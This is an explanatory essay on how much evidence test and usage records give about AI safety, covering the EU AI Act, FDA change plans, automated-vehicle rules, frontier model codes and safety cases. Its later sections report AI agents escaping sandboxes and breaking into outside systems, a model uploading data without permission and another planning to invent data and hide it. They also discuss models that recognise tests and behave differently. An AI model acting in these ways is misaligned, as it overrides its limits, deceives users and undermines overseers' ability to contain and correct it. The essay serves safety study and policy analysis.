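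Such a restriction reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, as long as the safeguards hold and nobody else gains access to a tester's account. But it provides little evidence for the next stage. If carefully chosen security specialists don't misuse the model for a month, we still know almost nothing about what criminals would do with it.

### When low exposure is a good safety argument

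Suppose a hospital tries an AI component on 200 patients, and the component seriously harms one patient in 1,000. The expected number of serious harms is 0.2, so the trial will probably cause none. Low exposure is a good argument that the trial is safe, because the harm falls only on the patients in it, the hospital controls how many there are, and staff can stop after the first sign of trouble. The argument doesn't extend to using the component on 200,000 patients, which would seriously harm about 200 of them. A software developer can make that thousandfold increase in a day, while a drug company would have to manufacture every additional dose.

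A very low dose of a chemical may do no harm, whereas using an AI component less often makes its failures less frequent but no less severe.

The argument is much weaker when one event could harm many people who never used the component, such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. Suppose society would accept a one-in-1,000 chance of such an event each year, and the component handles 1,000 requests a day. The event must then occur in fewer than one in 365 million requests, and showing this with 95% confidence would take 3,000 years of use without an event. Cutting use to ten requests a day would make the event 100 times less likely, but evidence would also accumulate 100 times more slowly. Showing that the yearly risk was below one in 1,000 would still take 3,000 years.

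A developer therefore needs other evidence, such as tests showing that the component can't provide the help an attacker would need or that independent barriers would stop an attack. A staged release can still help if the developer stops it after a near miss, since stopping after the first disaster would be too late. Bishop and colleagues allow "mishap" to mean an event that could have caused an accident, so the same calculation could apply to attacks that a barrier blocked at the last moment.

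## What AI regulators and developers now accept as evidence

Few rules for AI require a developer to show a failure rate at a stated confidence level. Most require testing before release, data collection afterwards and a procedure for handling changes, but let the developer decide how good the results must be. Developers of general-purpose models still set most of their own requirements.

### The EU AI Act

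The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, places its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems, which include some safety components. The 2024 text defines a safety component as part of a product or AI system that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A component can therefore qualify even if nobody designed it to protect anyone. A safety component is high-risk if one of the EU product laws listed in the Act covers the product and requires an outside body to assess it. The Act also separately lists high-risk uses, such as emergency patient triage and safety components in the electricity supply.

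The Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law, so a pedestrian detector in a car doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements directly. A health chatbot might have to meet them as a medical device or as a triage system, depending mostly on the purpose its provider states. A provider who describes the service as general health information may avoid them.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Providers must define these before testing, so they can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results. But the Act doesn't specify the thresholds or a confidence level. One maker of triage software could set a limit of 1% for missed emergencies and another could set 10%, and each would have to defend its choice.

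After release, the provider must actively and systematically collect data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, so keeping a file of complaints would not be enough. Users such as hospitals must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, which means the log of its advice may be gone if a wrongly reassured patient falls ill a year later.

The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone has died. An incident is serious only if it leads to harm such as death, serious injury or major disruption of critical infrastructure. If a chatbot tells a hundred people with emergencies to wait, but all of them go to hospital anyway, the provider has no serious incident to report. Its own monitoring data should include those hundred failures, if the provider can detect them.

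The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance don't count, even when the system keeps learning in use. The Act can be less strict about new versions than IEC 61508 because it does not accept a service record in place of testing. But if a supplier replaces the language model inside a triage product, the product's maker can't know whether the change affects compliance without retesting the product.

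High-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption doesn't depend on a system's operating record. It also gives a provider a reason to leave an old system unchanged even when a redesign would make it safer.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the Act's monitoring duties will produce little evidence about high-risk systems.

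### Planned changes to medical devices

A US manufacturer normally needs a new FDA decision before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A developer that retrains its software every few months would therefore have to apply repeatedly. In 2022, Congress allowed FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI devices, issued in December 2024, recommends that each plan have three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing it. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they interact. If a new version fails the protocol's tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

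Suppose a device that detects bleeding in brain scans must find at least 90% of bleeds. The plan could require each new version to miss no more than 21 bleeds in 300 fresh scans that contain one, which supports the 90% claim with 95% confidence (the limits are invented). A version that finds exactly 90% would still pass nearly one time in 20. If the manufacturer tested ten such versions, the chance that at least one would pass is more than a third. Reusing the same 300 scans would weaken the test further, because developers would gradually adapt the model to them.

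The 2022 law also limits how much a series of changes can add up to. When another company claims that its device is substantially equivalent to one with a plan, it must compare its device with the version FDA originally cleared or approved, not with a version changed later under the plan.

FDA also accepts what it calls real-world evidence, which comes from ordinary medical care through sources such as health records, insurance claims and patient registries. It judges whether the data are relevant to the question and reliable enough to answer it. In December 2025, it announced that it would no longer always require identifiable data on each patient, and issued new guidance for devices. Manufacturers can therefore use large databases whose owners can't release individual records, but FDA's reviewers will be less able to check individual cases.

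Relevant data for an AI device would have to show which software version was running and what the correct answer was. Establishing the correct answer may take a separate study, as with Epic's sepsis model. FDA has not settled how manufacturers should watch for declining performance once a device is in use, and in September 2025 it asked the public for methods.

### Automated vehicles

Since 2022, the EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to their preamble on EUR-Lex, manufacturers need a safety management system and must report specified data from vehicles in use, and authorities assess their validation results, including those from simulation. The rules also include an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers can use other measures. Supporting that limit with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death,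 or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour, which is nearly three times Waymo's driverless total.

In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. The main regulation, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force, although news reports described the rules as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It takes effect after that period unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the number of countries at 62, so at least 13 would have to object to block the regulation.

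Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to it. They voted to add the same rules, as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, to a separate 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, according to Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. The rules are not yet binding in the United States. NHTSA is preparing separate voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives July 2027 as the end of the comment period.

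The UN rules set a stricter benchmark than the average human driver Waymo uses. A draft approved by a UN working party in January requires a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Without a crash rate for careful drivers, a manufacturer has to define how such a driver would act in particular situations. An earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping defined how a driver would respond when another car cuts in from the next lane. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.

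The co-chair of the group that drafted the new rules told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and reports from vehicles in use than on tests with fixed pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026)). The safety case must show that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. Its evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). Manufacturers must also show that their simulations and other test environments are credible, and independent auditors examine the manufacturers' safety management (UN News (2026)).

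A fixed test is easy to apply, but a developer can tune a car to pass it. A safety case can cover situations that no standard test includes, such as a closed motorway ramp or a stopped school bus. But two approval authorities may judge the same case differently, and all countries in the 1958 agreement would then have to accept the more lenient decision. In autumn 2026, officials were still revising the guidance on interpreting the rules.

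Once the vehicles are on the road, manufacturers must monitor their performance continuously and store safety-related data. These duties correct one weakness of approval based on tests, because the regulator can still learn of situations that the developer overlooked. Regulators can calculate a crash rate from the reports only if the reports also give the distance driven. The motoring federation FIA says in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the regulations should be seen as the start of an evolving framework and not as "definitive validation" of the technology.

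### Rules for general-purpose models

Unlike a carmaker, which can describe the task its system will perform, the developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't know most of the ways customers will use it. Regulators therefore ask about a few severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices meet both laws. The framework's risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released. They also cover some models used only inside the company, but just for the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

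Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under the Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, a developer normally has to bring in outside evaluators, but can skip this for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have passed the Code's risk assessment. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

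Being on sale before July 2025 proves very little about an AI model's safety, just as being on sale before 1976 proved very little about a medical device's. The Code compensates by setting conditions for the new model, which must raise no new kinds of severe risk, score no higher than the old model on relevant capability tests, and have no known difference that would increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could meet these conditions, but a new flagship model generally could not, because developers build flagships to score higher.

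### What a model's track record supports

A developer could also use an earlier model's record more directly, and argue that hundreds of millions of people used it without a known catastrophe, so a similar successor is unlikely to cause one. This argument is reasonable for everyday use, because the record reflects what real users asked and nobody has to guess. In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, the previous model's rates of misbehaviour predicted its successor's about as well as the more elaborate forecast did.

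How much the argument supports depends on how often the record includes the use in question. Suppose a model has had a billion conversations without causing serious harm, and that its developer would have learned of any such harm. The shares below are invented:

| Type of use | Conversations in the record | 95% bound on serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 900 million | 1 in 300 million |
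| Medical emergencies | 2 million | 1 in 670,000 |
| Running a company's network without supervision | 100 | 1 in 33 |
| A task the old model could not do | 0 | None |

Unreported harm would weaken every bound. The bottom row stays empty however widely the model is used. A model that can't find flaws in well-defended software won't have exploited any, but that record is no evidence of how a successor that can find them will behave. If the successor also controls payments or power stations, the same error can do far more damage than it did in a conversation.

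The developer therefore has to show that the new model resembles the old one in the ways that matter, and the evidence for this comes mostly from tests. Those tests are misleading if the model can recognise them and acts differently when it does. Suppose a new model does something dangerous in one situation in 1,000, but recognises 95% of tests and always behaves safely in those. In 10,000 tests, it would fail 0.5 times on average, and there is a 61% chance that it would not fail at all. If it didn't, the usual calculation would give an upper bound of about one failure in 3,300, although the true rate in use is more than three times as high.

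This problem affects records from real use less than it affects tests, because most conversations are not tests. But a model that misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises will have a clean record until then, as the program that failed on 29 February did. OpenAI now advises developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set limits that block a model from going further, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

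### When containment fails

Developers also rely on past experience to judge whether they can contain a model. They run AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to keep an agent from reaching other systems. If 30,000 runs produce no escape, the 95% upper confidence bound on the escape rate is one in 10,000 runs.

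In 2026, AI agents at more than one company accessed outside systems during tests. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI's models got past limits on internet access during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*).

Earlier runs without an escape were poor evidence against this. The bound applies only to the models and tasks in the record. A model that is better at finding security flaws exposes the same sandbox to conditions it has not faced before, much as Ariane 5 did to software from Ariane 4. Runs of the same model in the same sandbox also share any weakness, so once one agent finds a way out, many others may be able to use it. Undetected escapes are also recorded as successes.

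OpenAI has since stopped relying on sandboxes alone. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system. These escape attempts are much better evidence than a history of uneventful runs, because they test the barrier against the hardest challenge available. The evidence goes out of date when the next model is more capable than the ones that did the testing.

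In September, OpenAI also published six reports of unexpected behaviour during training and evaluation. One model uploaded research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite the file in its answer. Another left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Such reports can cover incidents that caused no harm, so they can reveal problems much earlier than a list of injuries would. As Hürriyet Daily News notes, however, they don't indicate how often the behaviour occurs, so six reports could come from a thousand runs or a billion.

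### Safety cases before training continues

The 2024 paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that developers of the most capable models explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Most later work dealt with deployment. The July incident showed that a model can do damage outside the company before its developer has decided whether to release it.

OpenAI's first response was to keep its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August 2026. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the results. The company wanted to collect "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Alignment means that the model acts as its developers intend. Smaller runs limit the possible damage, but they provide weaker evidence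 about dangerous abilities that appear only in the larger run.

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI accepts that it will be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

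Under the guidelines, the documentation covers three kinds of protection:

- **Training for alignment.** Developers check the training tasks for flaws that would let a model earn a high score by cheating, so that training doesn't reward it for doing so.
- **Containment.** They secure both the sandbox and the computers that host it, and store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
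- **Monitoring.** They watch for misbehaviour as it happens and set a time limit for responding to urgent alerts. If nobody responds in time, the run pauses automatically.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the review process in the most detail. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report that the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If a newly found security flaw could invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause every run that the flaw affects.

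This last rule resembles the safety performance indicators in the standards for autonomous vehicles, because permission can be withdrawn as well as granted when new evidence appears. The monitors are harder to assess. OpenAI wants them to have high recall, meaning they catch most instances of known kinds of misbehaviour. If a monitor hypothetically caught 99% of 1,000 such instances in a run, it would miss about ten. Nobody can measure its recall for kinds of misbehaviour that are still unidentified.

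By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases internally and required a safety review before moving a model from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. On 30 November, it proposed industry-wide limits under which developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). The other evaluations are needed because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

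These are a company's proposals for itself and its competitors. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and gave this as a reason for common standards. No law yet requires a developer to submit a safety case before continuing a training run.

### What safety engineers object to

Safety engineers have criticised the way AI developers and institutes adapted the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviews this work on frontier AI and finds that it mostly tries to justify a finished system at the moment of deployment. The paper argues that these safety cases treat a system as safe because its developer could not find a problem with it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. An airliner is safe to fly because its engineers made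 careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

They also find gaps in the reasoning. One published template for a safety case goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without arguing why the evidence supports it. If a model fails every hacking task in a test, the safety case still has to explain why those tasks represent real attacks and why a skilled attacker could not get more out of the model than the testers did.

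OpenAI's September proposal partly addresses this criticism, because it applies before training continues and includes decisions about data and scoring. But The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a model's life into separate safety cases this way, because a decision made in early training can create a hazard that appears only in use. The stages OpenAI described in November cover more of the model's life, though a separate review at each stage could still miss such a connection.

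Frontier safety cases also tend to describe what a model can do without specifying where people will use it. Habli and colleagues want them to cover the surrounding software, its users and the organisation responsible for it. A model that gives a wrong dose is a different hazard in a hospital, where a pharmacist checks prescriptions, than on a patient's phone. If a model has thousands of uses, no developer could write a full case for each one. One workable division is for the model's developer to provide evidence about its general abilities and safeguards, and for the company behind each product to make the case for that product.

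Lee and colleagues point out that a conventional safety case starts from a specification and a list of known hazards, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, a problem that better argument alone can't solve. They recommend updating the case as new results arrive. That works for a released model whose new abilities come to light gradually. It helps less before a training run, when the developer has to argue about abilities the model doesn't have yet.

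Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt argues that the format harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe may stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint applies to cases that merely confirm a decision already made. OpenAI's dissenting report is a sensible precaution against that kind of case, but its author, the team that wants to continue the run and the leaders who can veto it all work for OpenAI.
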